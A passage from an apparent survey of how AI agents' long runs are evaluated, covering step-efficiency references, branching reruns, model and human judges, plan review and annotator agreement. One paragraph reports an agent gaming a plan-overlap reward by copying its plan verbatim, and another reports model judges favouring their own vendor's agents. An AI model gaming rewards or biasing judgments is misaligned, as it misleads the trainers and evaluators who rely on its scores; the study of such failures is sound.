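where $r_t$ is 1 if the agent completed task $t$ and 0 if not, $\bar{t}_{\text{fail}}$ is the average number of steps on failed tasks, and $S$ is the step limit. The best of 16 agents completed 41.4% of the tasks but scored only 15.6%. Its score fell to 9.6% when the reference counted all the actions that a person could take from the same screenshot as one step.

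Abhyankar and colleagues report that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. These figures match 41.4 divided by 15.6 and by 9.6, so they seem to include the penalty for failed tasks. If failed runs used half the step limit on average, the agent's successful runs would have averaged about 75% efficiency by the single-action count, which is much less wasteful than the reported figures suggest. The penalty also depends on the step limit. An agent that always fails after 20 steps loses 40% of its score under a limit of 50 and 20% under a limit of 100.

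Agents have improved a lot since then. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates of 78.7% to 86.1% on a revised version of OSWorld, above the human reference of 72.4%. Success rate alone is therefore less useful for comparing the best agents. In the paper's own tests, Kimi K3 matched GPT-6 Astra's score on OSWorld but took 4.4 times as long per task. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of an interface, still compares them with people. Gemini 3 Flash passed 95.2% of the tasks, but only 56.1% within the number of steps a person needed, even though each of the agent's steps could include up to four actions.

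A high step count doesn't show what went wrong. Abhyankar and colleagues describe a run in which an agent called GTA1 had to make Bing the default search engine and spent 72 of its 100 steps in loops. The agent correctly planned to open the list of search engines in the settings and scroll to Bing, but a separate model that turned each planned action into screen coordinates kept giving locations on the browser's tab bar.

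The reference also has to be fair to someone who doesn't yet know the solution. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of games whose rules the player must discover, records both the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands a game and the fewest that people needed on a first attempt. The difference is the number of extra actions needed to explore. In the date test, someone who already knows the cause needs only two steps, but the five-step run that first finds the cause is a fairer reference for the agent.

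A lucky guess shouldn't set the standard either. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) defines the reference as the cheapest run that succeeds with a required reliability, and measures waste as

$$\frac{C_{\text{actual}} - C_{\text{min}}}{C_{\text{min}}}$$

If the agent repairs the date test in 40 steps and the reference takes 5, the agent's waste is 7. The measure applies only to successful runs, so it gives no figure for the original run, which used 40 steps and failed.

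Even when the reference is good, some extra steps may be worthwhile. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) had people handle requests to a simulated ride-hailing service and used their median numbers of tool calls and messages as the reference. Other people then compared pairs of successful agent runs and chose the more efficient one. A score fitted to some of these choices predicted others 90.6% of the time when the runs differed in the number of messages to the user. When the runs differed only in tool calls, the score did no better than chance, and people also agreed with each other least about these pairs. An extra message usually annoys the user, but an extra tool call may be either a useless search or a sensible check of the pickup point.

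For many long tasks, nobody knows the shortest solution. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, therefore divides each run's score by its number of steps. This ratio can rank agents, but it can't show whether they are all far from a good solution.

### Branching from the same state

The rerun test for a suspected mistake can also compare two options at any other decision. The judge restores the state $s$ just before the decision, runs the agent $k$ times with its original action $a$ and $k$ times with an alternative $a'$, and takes the difference between the average results:

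$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j(s,a') - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j(s,a)$$

Both groups start with the same task, history and remaining budget, so any difference comes from the action or from luck. The estimate is based on how the agent usually continues, so it differs from the step's regret, which is based on the best possible continuation. A good alternative can therefore look worthless if the agent can't follow it up well.

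The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. Suppose the agent succeeds 30% of the time after its original action and 50% of the time after the alternative. With eight continuations of each, the typical error in the estimated difference is 24 percentage points, more than the true difference of 20. With 100 of each, it is about 7 points. Testing every decision in a 40-step run with 100 continuations of each action, and about 20 steps left on average, would take 160,000 steps, equivalent to 4,000 complete runs. Judges should therefore use this method only for the few decisions they already suspect.

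During a run, GTA1 uses a version of this comparison that takes less computation. At each step, it calls a model at least four times to propose actions, and a judge picks one without trying out the others. This didn't help in the Bing run, because the same faulty model chose the coordinates whichever proposal the judge picked.

Branches also share everything that happened before they split. The research agent in an earlier example bought a dataset at step 4, which lowered the best result it could get from 0.9 to 0.3. If a judge branches at step 20 to compare ways of cleaning the data, no branch can do better than 0.3. The branches will score about the same, and the agent's cleaning will look like a sound choice. The judge can find the loss of 0.6 only by branching before the purchase.

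A false belief carries over in the same way. At step 10 of the date test, the history is already full of work on the export module. If the agent keeps editing that module in every branch, they all fail and the estimated difference is zero, even though the agent could still have repaired the fault. To avoid this, the judge can branch from an earlier step or remove the failed work from the history, as TreeFlex does when it backtracks.

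Some states can't be restored, for instance after the agent has sent an email or spent money. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) has a model predict what the environment would return, so that the agent can simulate several runs and carry out only the one that scores best. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 52.4% with one simulated run to 78.7% with 16. But the simulator's predictions must be correct. If they were based on the agent's mistaken belief that the export module was at fault, they might show an edit making the test pass when it wouldn't.

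### Comparing whole runs

Separate runs of the same task can differ from the first step, so comparing them can reveal an early decision that all the branches of one run would share. In a typical method, described in *ArenaRL* (2026), a model judge reads the request and two complete runs, including their reasoning and tool calls. It scores both runs on logic, tool use and the reliability of the answer, then repeats the comparison in reverse order because model judges can favour a run for its position.

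*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) shows that comparing runs side by side can help. GPT-4.1 attempted 165 questions that required web searches and work with files:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One run | 55.8% |
| Four runs, majority vote | 56.8% |
| Four runs, each scored separately | 59.4% |
| Four runs, compared side by side | 63.0% |
| One run, with four candidate actions compared at each step | 58.8% |

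Comparing whole runs did better than comparing actions by about seven questions. On the hardest questions, comparing actions did better, but only by about two questions. Each method also had to pick out a correct answer, so the table doesn't show whether the judge preferred better plans.

### What Plan-RewardBench tests

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested the comparison itself. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains 1,171 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair deal with the same request and have the same tools, and the judge must choose the better one. The pairs cover four situations:

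- planning a complex task (484 pairs)
- recovering from errors (361)
- requests for which the tools are irrelevant or missing (275)
- requests that the agent should refuse for safety reasons (51)

Most of the runs (70%) are ordinary attempts by several models. Another 8% contain faults inserted by fixed rules, such as dropping a budget limit or repeating a failed call. The remaining 22% are near misses, which the researchers made in four steps:

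1. They started with a run that had received a top score.
2. They had a model rewrite some of the agent's text to introduce one fault, such as relying on a condition that the user had since changed.
3. They kept the tool calls and their results exactly as they were.
4. They discarded the edited run if its length or format gave the fault away, or if the edit had created an unintended contradiction.

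A panel of model judges then scored the runs, and the researchers paired high-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones. They kept only pairs where a separate direct comparison gave the same result. Two people who checked a sample mostly agreed on which run was better.

Near misses are good for testing whether a judge reads carefully. But the edited run keeps the same tool calls as the original, so the pair can't test whether a judge recognises a better course of action. The pairs of ordinary runs are more relevant to strategy, though even there the planning criteria mostly cover whether the agent completed every part of the request, chose suitable tools and avoided repeated calls. An agent that patched the wrong module without repeating itself would lose marks for failing, but the criteria don't cover whether its approach was reasonable.

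### How well the judges did

Guessing would give 50%. The table shows some of the judges, including a specialised reward model, Inf-ORM, which scores each run separately:

| Judge | Average | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Irrelevant or missing tools | Safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0% | 68.8% | 73.8% | 63.7% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 69.6% | 61.6% | 66.8% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
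| Inf-ORM (70 billion parameters) | 69.2% | 65.0% | 69.8% | 66.9% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.1% | 47.5% | 67.3% | 75.6% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 45.8% | 69.4% | 69.7% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 60.2% | 68.7% | 60.3% | 57.4% |

No judge averaged more than 70%, and Qwen-Plus had the best result on hard multi-turn planning, at 68.8%. GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals but did slightly worse than chance on hard planning, 14 points below a model with 4 billion parameters. That group has only 73 pairs, so GPT-5's result is consistent with guessing, but its 23-point gap to Qwen-Plus is too large to be due to chance alone. The researchers don't explain the gap. The labels come from other models applying detailed criteria, so GPT-5 may have weighed the same faults differently.

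Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Judges that read both runs together declined most steeply. However, the longest single run in the benchmark has fewer than 30,000 tokens, so only pairs of unusually long runs can exceed 32,000, and there are probably few such pairs. The results therefore suggest that judges are less accurate on long runs, but don't give a reliable estimate of how much less.

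Wang, Hu and colleagues also examined the judges' mistakes. When no tool was needed, judges often marked down a direct answer and preferred an agent that made pointless tool calls. After an error, they tended to reward any retry, even an exact repeat of the failed call. When a user changed the request partway through, weaker judges often gave credit for completing the original request. These habits are a particular problem for judging strategy, because a run with a poor plan usually contains more tool calls and retries than one that goes straight to the cause.

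Even an unreliable judge can be useful for choosing among runs. In a separate test of tool use, the researchers had several judges pick one of four attempts at each task. Taking the first attempt scored 48.7, and Qwen-Plus's choices scored 55.1. A perfect judge would have scored 61.5, so Qwen-Plus achieved about half of the possible improvement. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents produced many more correct solutions than they could pick out from their own runs.

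### Have newer judges been tested?

The strongest judges in Plan-RewardBench date from 2025. Researchers have since tested newer models on related tasks, with mixed results. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged whether long computer-use runs had succeeded. Its accuracy, averaged over successful and failed runs, was 68.6% when it simply answered a prompt and 80.9% when it worked as an agent with tools. *OSReward* (2026) tested 27 judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on single runs. The judges had to decide whether each run had succeeded and, in one version of the prompt, also rate the run's efficiency.

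Comparing agents remains difficult. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) used recent judges, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to compare two older agents on customer-service tasks. The best judge's comparisons had a correlation of only 0.34 with the real differences, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Three of the four judges counted failures as successes more often for the stronger agent, while GPT-6 Sol more often counted that agent's successes as failures. In *GAUGE* (2026), Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ranked 25 agents roughly correctly overall, but both put GPT agents in the top three places, well above their ranks by measured success.

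None of these tests required judges to decide which of two runs followed the better plan. The results suggest that newer judges are better at recognising success, especially when they can investigate with tools, but they don't show that the problem with hard planning pairs has been solved.

### When every run follows the same poor plan

A comparison can expose a fault only if the other run or reference doesn't share it. If eight agents all make the mistake of spending 40 steps on the export module, a judge who compares them will prefer the one with the tidiest module. In the side-by-side reviews in *AgentLens* (2026), two coding agents that fail identically tie, because the score measures only the difference between them. Training methods that compare runs within a group can't learn from such a tie.

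Reference solutions can have the same limitation. Abhyankar and colleagues mostly left scripts out of their reference solutions because a typical user wouldn't write one. A spreadsheet task may therefore have a 13-action reference solution even if a short script would finish it in two actions, and an agent that takes the 13 actions counts as perfectly efficient.

More runs of the same agent help only if it sometimes chooses a different plan. Suppose it checks the library version in 2% of its runs. The chance that at least one of eight runs does so is

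$$1 - 0.98^8 \approx 15\%$$

Replacing four of the runs with runs by another agent that checks the version 30% of the time raises the chance to about 78%, without adding any runs.

*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* found a similar benefit with real models. Four runs of GPT-4.1 produced at least one correct answer on 69.1% of the questions. One run each of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 74.6%, although the other three models were weaker than GPT-4.1 on their own. A judge with only one model can create variety by giving the runs different starting assumptions, for example by telling one that the export module works correctly. Changing only the wording of the prompt may produce eight versions of the same plan.

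An expert can suggest a plan that none of the agents would have tried, and doesn't have to carry it out. For the date test, the expert could simply write "compare the installed packages with the requirements file before editing anything". The judge can give this plan to the same agent and run it several times. If the agent now succeeds much more often, the fault was in its original plan, not in its ability to carry one out. Wang, Lu and colleagues did something similar when they gave PEARL's plans to GPT-4o, which raised its success rate on ToolHop from 49.0% to 55.5%.

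Comparing agents with experts can also reveal weaknesses that current agents share. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared coding agents with expert human contestants on programming-contest problems. The experts gained more and more from additional effort. Beyond a certain point, the agents did no better, and often worse, than if they had started afresh several times and kept the best attempt. Comparing the agents only with each other would not have shown how much more a good strategy could gain from the same extra effort. Experts have habits of their own, though, so a judge should see an expert's alternative succeed in a run before using it as the standard.

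## Reviewing the plan before it is carried out

A judge doesn't have to wait for a run to fail. If the agent writes its plan down first, someone can question or change it while a mistake still costs nothing. The research agent that bought the wrong dataset, for example, might have planned to:

1. Buy the larger dataset.
2. Clean it.
3. Compare rents before and after the 2019 law.

Reading these lines takes seconds, whereas the run took 60 steps. One question about when the data begin would have prevented the purchase.

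But a review like this helps only if a reader can judge how good a plan is by reading it and the agent then follows the plan, and neither condition reliably holds.

### Do agents follow the plans they write?

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four benchmarks. These were the household tasks of ALFWorld, two sets of website tasks called Mind2Web and WebArena, and the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Before acting, the model chose one of four planning modes:

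- *Predefined*: the agent fixes a complete list of steps and doesn't change it.
- *Sequential*: the agent follows one path and may revise the rest of it after each step.
- *Hierarchical*: the agent divides the task into subgoals, and the subgoals into smaller tasks.
- *Search*: the agent draws up several competing plans and picks one.

The model then wrote a plan, which it kept in its prompt while it worked in the usual ReAct loop. Afterwards, a program matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. It counted the plan as kept if every step it could check appeared in the planned order, with any number of extra actions in between. The table gives the range across the three models:

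| Benchmark | All plans kept | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

The paper's headline figure is that agents kept 22–45% of their plans on the first three benchmarks, but this range excludes Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench.

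Some of the decline with length occurs because longer plans give an agent more chances to deviate. An agent that follows each step 80% of the time would follow 33% of its five-step plans in full, and 11% of its ten-step plans. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's decline from the second column to the third is about what this calculation predicts, but Qwen's and Gemma's are much steeper. Agents also followed hierarchical plans in full less often than sequential ones, though the hierarchical plans were usually about twice as long.

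These percentages are rough. When two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, they agreed on whether the agent had kept its plan in 71% of cases. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.35, where 1 is perfect. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

Leaving a plan can also be the right decision. Suppose the agent with the failing date test plans to list the installed packages, read the requirements file and then edit the export module. If it finds the wrong version of a package, it should drop the edit, but the program would count the plan as broken. Sequential plans allow such changes by definition. The low figures therefore show that someone who approves a plan can't assume the agent will carry it out, not that agents behave badly.

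### How much a plan's text reveals

Oota and colleagues also had a model judge score each plan from 0 to 3. The judge saw the goal, the available tools and the plan, but nothing of the run. It considered whether the plan covered the whole goal, used suitable tools, put the steps in a sensible order and avoided needless work. These are the results for DeepSeek on ALFWorld, including runs in which special software enforced the plan:

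| How the agent worked | Average plan score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in the prompt only | 2.84 | 48% |
| Predefined, enforced | 2.75 | 55% |
| Sequential, enforced | 2.84 | 64% |
| Hierarchical, enforced | 2.72 | 85% |
| Search, enforced | 2.53 | 91% |

The differences in success between rows mostly reflect the software, so it is fairer to compare plans within each row. There, better-scored plans hardly succeeded more often. Across two models and all five ways of working, the correlation between score and success was never above 0.18, which would explain only about 3% of the variation in success. With 134 tasks, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.17.

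This evidence comes from one judge, Gemma-4-26B, on one benchmark, and another judge might do better. Most plans scored close to 3, and so little variation makes any correlation hard to detect.

Still, the date test shows that a plan's text can be a poor guide to its quality. A plan to reproduce the failure, open the export module, write the time zone explicitly and rerun the test is short, feasible and well ordered, but it depends on the assumption that the fault is in the export module. The judge's instructions are to mark down unsupported assumptions, which would first require it to detect this one.

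### Software that enforces the plan

In the enforced runs, the declared mode determined which program ran the agent. For example, the hierarchical program gave each subgoal to a separate worker and combined the results. The table shows DeepSeek's success rates. "Best mode" is the mode that did best when the researchers used it for every task.

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Model's own choice of mode, enforced | Best mode, enforced |
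|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference, and on two benchmarks the agent did slightly worse with one. Enforcing the plan helped most on ALFWorld, where success rose from 48% to 92%. But besides holding the agent to a plan, the search program carries out an average of 3.3 candidate plans per task, each from a fresh start, and a judge then picks the most promising run. This is closer to comparing whole runs than to reviewing a plan beforehand, and it works only where the agent can start again without consequences.

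To check how much of the gain came from the extra attempts, the researchers ran the agent three times without a plan and had the same judge choose among the runs. This raised DeepSeek's success on ALFWorld from 44.0% to 52.6%. A perfect judge, one that always found a successful run when there was one, would have reached 60.0%, so extra attempts explain a small part of DeepSeek's gain. They explain more of Qwen's gain, because Qwen reached 79.6% with search and would have reached 75.8% with three runs without a plan and a perfect judge. On SWE-bench, three runs without a plan did slightly better than search for both models.

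The hierarchical program reached 84.0% on ALFWorld without having the agent make several complete attempts at a task, though it used more tokens than the ordinary loop. The predefined program, which never lets the agent change its plan, reached only 55.6%. Holding the agent to its plan therefore seems to matter less than giving it a good way to divide the work or try alternatives.

The models were also poor at choosing a mode. When Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, expected success stayed about the same, so there was no sign that the models matched the mode to the task. Showing the models eight worked examples improved DeepSeek's results on ALFWorld by up to 16 percentage points, but the gains elsewhere were much smaller. So when an agent says it will "search" or "break the task down", a reviewer should not take that as a sign that it has understood the problem.

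### Scoring a plan by the difference it makes

If a plan's quality is hard to judge from its text, a trainer can measure what happens when an agent uses the plan, most obviously whether the agent succeeds. But a capable agent may succeed despite a poor plan, and rewarding the plan for that success teaches the planner to write more poor plans.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, avoid this by comparing runs with and without the plan. Their method, EAGLET, trains a separate planner whose plans other agents carry out. It tests each plan on two versions of the same small model, a novice and an expert that has had extra training on the tasks. Each version attempts the task once with the plan and once without it. The planner's reward from each version is

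$$\hat{R} = R \cdot (1+\alpha)^{\,n-m}$$

where $R$ is 1 if the version completed more of the task with the plan than without it, and 0 otherwise. The run took $n$ steps without the plan and $m$ steps with it, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The method adds the rewards from the two versions, so a plan does best if it helps both.

Suppose the expert solves a task with or without the plan, while the novice fails in 20 steps without it and succeeds in 18 with it. The plan scores 0 for the expert and $1.2^2 = 1.44$ for the novice. A useless plan would score 0 for both, even though the expert would still have succeeded.

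The rule has some odd effects. A plan earns nothing from an agent that already completes the task without it, even if the plan halves the number of steps. When a plan helps, the bonus for shorter runs grows very quickly. A plan that makes one version succeed instead of fail and saves it ten steps earns 6.2, while a plan that makes both succeed but saves no steps earns 2. Luck also affects the score, because each version attempts the task only once with the plan and once without it. If an agent succeeds at random half the time, a useless plan will appear to have helped it a quarter of the time.

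Even so, the trained planner helped agents much stronger than the ones it had trained with. Across ALFWorld, the online shop WebShop and a set of simulated science experiments, GPT-4.1's average score rose from 75.5 to 82.2 and GPT-5's from 84.5 to 88.1. GPT-5 also needed fewer steps on the two benchmarks where Si and colleagues counted them, averaging 9.4 instead of 11.4. The planner had only 8 billion parameters, but it had trained in the same environments, so it may have helped partly by passing on facts about how they work.

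Training the planner by comparing results with and without its plan accounts for a modest part of the gain. On ALFWorld, GPT-4.1 scored 75.5 without a plan and 84.0 with EAGLET's plans. When the researchers instead trained the planner on how much of the task the novice completed, GPT-4.1 scored 81.5.

Another approach is to train a single model both to write plans and to follow them. *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this in three stages. The model is rewarded first for following plans written by DeepSeek-V3, then for writing good plans, and finally for completing tasks efficiently with its own plans, which it updates after every step. After this training, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 70.4 on six benchmarks, compared with 63.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the environments in training, gave most of the scores and judged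 the final results, so the model may partly have learned to produce what DeepSeek-V3 scores highly.

Rewarding an agent for following its plan can also backfire, as it did in *Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The agent breaks a question into smaller questions before it searches. When its answer is completely wrong, it can still earn some reward if its reasoning at each step shares enough words with the matching small question. In an early version, more overlap always meant more reward. After about 90 training steps, the model was copying its plan word for word into its reasoning, and training collapsed. The researchers fixed this by giving the full reward for any overlap above 0.25, so that further copying earned nothing extra. Removing this capped reward lowered accuracy on multi-part questions by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points.

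### When people review the plan

People might do better than automatic judges, since they know what they want and may notice a false assumption. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online participants. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote plans for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. The study varied whether participants could edit the plans, and whether they could check and correct each action as the agent worked or it ran automatically.

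All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. Among the 127 who could not edit the plans, trust averaged about 87% for both the flawed plans and the sound ones. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans were convincing because they were clearly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for.

The agent paid off the credit card in 78% of automatic runs despite a flawed plan, so trusting such a plan was not always a mistake. Trust was most clearly misplaced in the currency task, which required two transactions. The plan put both into one step, but the agent performed only one action per step. The unedited plan never worked, yet at least 80% of these participants trusted it.

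Participants' edits repaired a few bad plans and damaged some good ones. The table compares participants who edited the agent's plan before letting it run automatically with those who let it run without editing the plan. The researchers rated plans from 1 to 5.

| Task | Plan rating, unedited | Plan rating, edited | Success, unedited | Success, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
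| Pay off a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Set an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

Success changed by a statistically clear amount only on the currency and alarm tasks. Together, those changes imply that editing fixed about 10% of runs that would have failed and broke about 21% of runs that would have succeeded. By the earlier rule for interventions, editing at those rates helps only if more than about two thirds of runs would fail without it.

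Checking actions during the run helped where a sound plan was not enough. In the Japan trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate rose from 6% to 23% when participants could correct its actions. He and colleagues conclude that involving users during the run helps more consistently than involving them in planning, though the improvement was statistically clear only on this task. Editing plans also made the work more demanding and frustrating. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

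These results may not apply to an expert reviewing a current agent. The participants were not specialists and had about half an hour for the whole study, the model was old, and the worst flaw came from this system's rule of one action per step. The researchers, who knew the correct actions and how the agent would interpret each step, gave ratings that predicted success with a correlation of 0.40, better than the judge's scores did in Oota and colleagues' study. But there were only six tasks, and the currency task, which had very low ratings and success, probably accounts for much of the correlation.

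Newer systems make it easier to correct a plan partway through. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the agent proposes a list of steps, and the user can edit it, ask for another or accept it. If the agent later needs a new plan, it asks for approval again. It also asks before any action that the developer has marked as irreversible, such as uploading a file. When it is unclear whether an action is irreversible, a model decides whether to ask. The paper's benchmark scores come from runs without a user, so they don't measure how much the user's review helps.

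*Cocoa* (2024), a system for academic researchers, lets the user and the agent divide the steps between them. For example, the agent can search for papers and the user can choose the most relevant ones. The user can also inspect and change the result of any step, then revise the plan from there. The developers had 16 researchers compare Cocoa with a chat interface that used the same agent, and rate how easy each was to use and steer. They note that a chat interface with an editable plan would have helped to identify what caused any difference.

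People who supervise agents at work may also be watching several at once. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) recreated this by having 12 employees of a technology company run three Magentic-UI tasks at the same time. A reviewer who is supervising several agents may give each plan less attention than He and colleagues' participants did.

### Five questions to ask about a plan

General impressions of a plan are unreliable, so a reviewer should look for specific information. Nobody has tested the following checklist as a whole, but each question checks for a fault that occurs in real runs. The table applies the checklist to two plans for the date test.

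| Question | Plan to edit the export module | Better plan |
|---|---|---|
| What does the plan assume? | The export module is at fault, though the plan doesn't mention this | The fault could be in the installed packages, in writing the file or in reading it |
| What is the first test? | Rerun the failing test after an edit | Compare the installed packages with the requirements file |
| What result would end this approach? | None | The time zone is present in the exported file |
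| What will the agent do then? | Try another edit | Examine how the date library reads the file |
| How much can it spend before reporting back? | All 40 steps | Five steps |

The question about assumptions matters most, because unverified assumptions were the largest single cause of failure in the runs Zhao and colleagues examined. Plans often leave out their assumptions. In Magentic-UI, for example, each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent responsible, but no place for assumptions. The reviewer can ask the agent to list what must be true for the plan to work, with the evidence for each item.

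The first test should be able to prove the plan's main assumption wrong. Rerunning the date test after an edit can't do this, because a failure could mean either a bad edit or the wrong module.

A stopping condition should depend on a result the agent can observe in its environment, as should the end of each part in a well-divided task. "Stop if the edits don't seem to help" leaves the decision to the agent, which can always think of another edit. The fallback plan then has to drop the assumption that failed, or it is just a retry.

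The budget needs a limit for each approach as well as for the whole task. Steps that the agent can't undo, such as buying a dataset, need a separate check, however little they cost.

If an answer is missing, sending the question back to the agent is usually safer than rewriting the plan, because a reviewer can easily damage a sound plan by rewriting it. Someone also has to check the answers during the run, because the agent may not follow the agreed plan. The harness can do some of this checking automatically. In the date test, it could pause the agent after five steps and prompt it to report whether it has compared the packages.

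## What human and model judges can tell about a long run

The results of checking a plan beforehand or reading the run afterwards depend on how well the judge can read the record. Developers usually test model judges by comparing them with people, so the reliability of human judges matters.

A simple test is to have two people label the same run independently and compare their answers. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieve:

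$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often they agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label.

### Four questions about every step

For the computer-use benchmark OSWorld-Pro, Wang, Zhang and colleagues had 25 annotators and reviewers label every step of 305 runs. For each step, they recorded which subgoal it was for, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. An annotator spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, and the whole project took over 5,000 person-hours, or about 18 minutes per step including the reviewer's time.

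At first, the reviewers only commented on the annotators' labels. They could point out particular faults precisely, but they found it hard to give comprehensive feedback on such long runs. The researchers then had each reviewer label the whole run before seeing the annotator's work, which also made it possible to measure agreement:

| Question about the step | Kappa between people | People's score | Best model's score |
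|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it for? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The scores in the last two columns are out of 100 and weight the rare and common answers equally. The best model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, came close to people on completion but was far behind on feasibility. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in about 15% of cases, so a judge that always answered "feasible" would score about 46, not much worse than the model's 61.9.

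More reasoning made the model worse at judging feasibility. With no reasoning, it scored 67.5 and called 9.7% of cases infeasible, compared with only 5.1% at the highest effort. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that feasibility is partly subjective, because a missing menu option may be in an unopened submenu. Deciding whether a plan can still work requires a similar judgement, and these results suggest that a model judge will tend to conclude that it can.

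### Agreement within a fixed plan

High agreement on these labels doesn't show that people can judge a choice of strategy. A model drafted each task's subgoals and people corrected them before anyone labelled a step, so the annotators never had to judge whether the agent should have pursued different ones. They could agree that an agent had reached every subgoal even if the plan was bound to fail. The rules also let them assign a step only to the current subgoal, the next one or none, which makes agreement easier but leaves no way to record a return to an earlier subgoal.

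The rule for progress is similarly limited, because a check normally counts only if it reveals something important, such as a fault in the previous approach. A sound check that finds nothing, such as listing the installed packages when the versions match, therefore gets no credit.

### Outcomes, errors, behaviour and plans

People agree well on whether a run completed its task. In *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), graduate students in AI checked long computer-use runs against lists of requirements. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.77 and 0.88, depending on which agent had produced the runs. A model judge agreed with people almost as well, with a kappa of 0.818 on 80 tasks. In all five disagreements, the model judge marked the task as failed when people had passed it.

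In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine graduate students judged 931 runs by agents operating phones. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time. Since about half the runs succeeded, this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.77. In the main comparison, the best model judge matched the final human label on 90.9% of runs.

There is less evidence on whether people can locate the error that caused a failure. Hu and colleagues' annotators also marked the step where this error occurred, but the agreement figures cover only the outcome. Locating the error is harder than judging the outcome because the first visible sign of an error came a median of 17 steps after it. The annotators also had help that most judges lack. Each task came with the correct value at every step, and a program had already compared these values with what the agent did.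 Zhao and colleagues' reviewers agreed closely on where runs went wrong, but they started from the same model-written draft.

For types of behaviour, Li, Paik and Sui (2026), in *LocalLSTC*, had two researchers look for five faults in 185 computer-use runs. A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the same runs separately. The table gives kappa for each fault:

| Fault | Between the two people | Model with each person |
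|---|---|---|
| Repeats an action that has made no progress | 0.792 | 0.795 and 0.692 |
| Stops without enough evidence of success | 0.665 | 0.574 and 0.399 |
| Loses track of the stage of the task | 0.649 | 0.615 and 0.503 |
| Responds to a known problem in a way that doesn't address it | 0.641 | 0.652 and 0.400 |
| Misjudges the result of an action | 0.615 | 0.572 and 0.403 |

The two researchers gave exactly the same set of labels to 63.2% of the runs. They agreed most about repetition, which is easy to see in the record. But a retry doesn't count as repetition if the agent makes an adjustment that could change the result, so many of the edits in the date test would not count. Those edits fit better under the fourth fault, responding to a known problem in a way that doesn't address it. The researchers agreed less about this fault. They applied the label to 28% and 18% of the runs, while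 the model's precision and recall imply that it applied the label to about 42%.

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun et al., 2026) offers a more general vocabulary of ten broad actions, such as planning and retrieving, and 46 narrower ones. Two people applying it agreed with a kappa of 0.87 for the broad actions and 0.72 for the narrower ones. They labelled only 20 sentences, all from research papers, so this is weak evidence of how well people would agree when labelling real runs.

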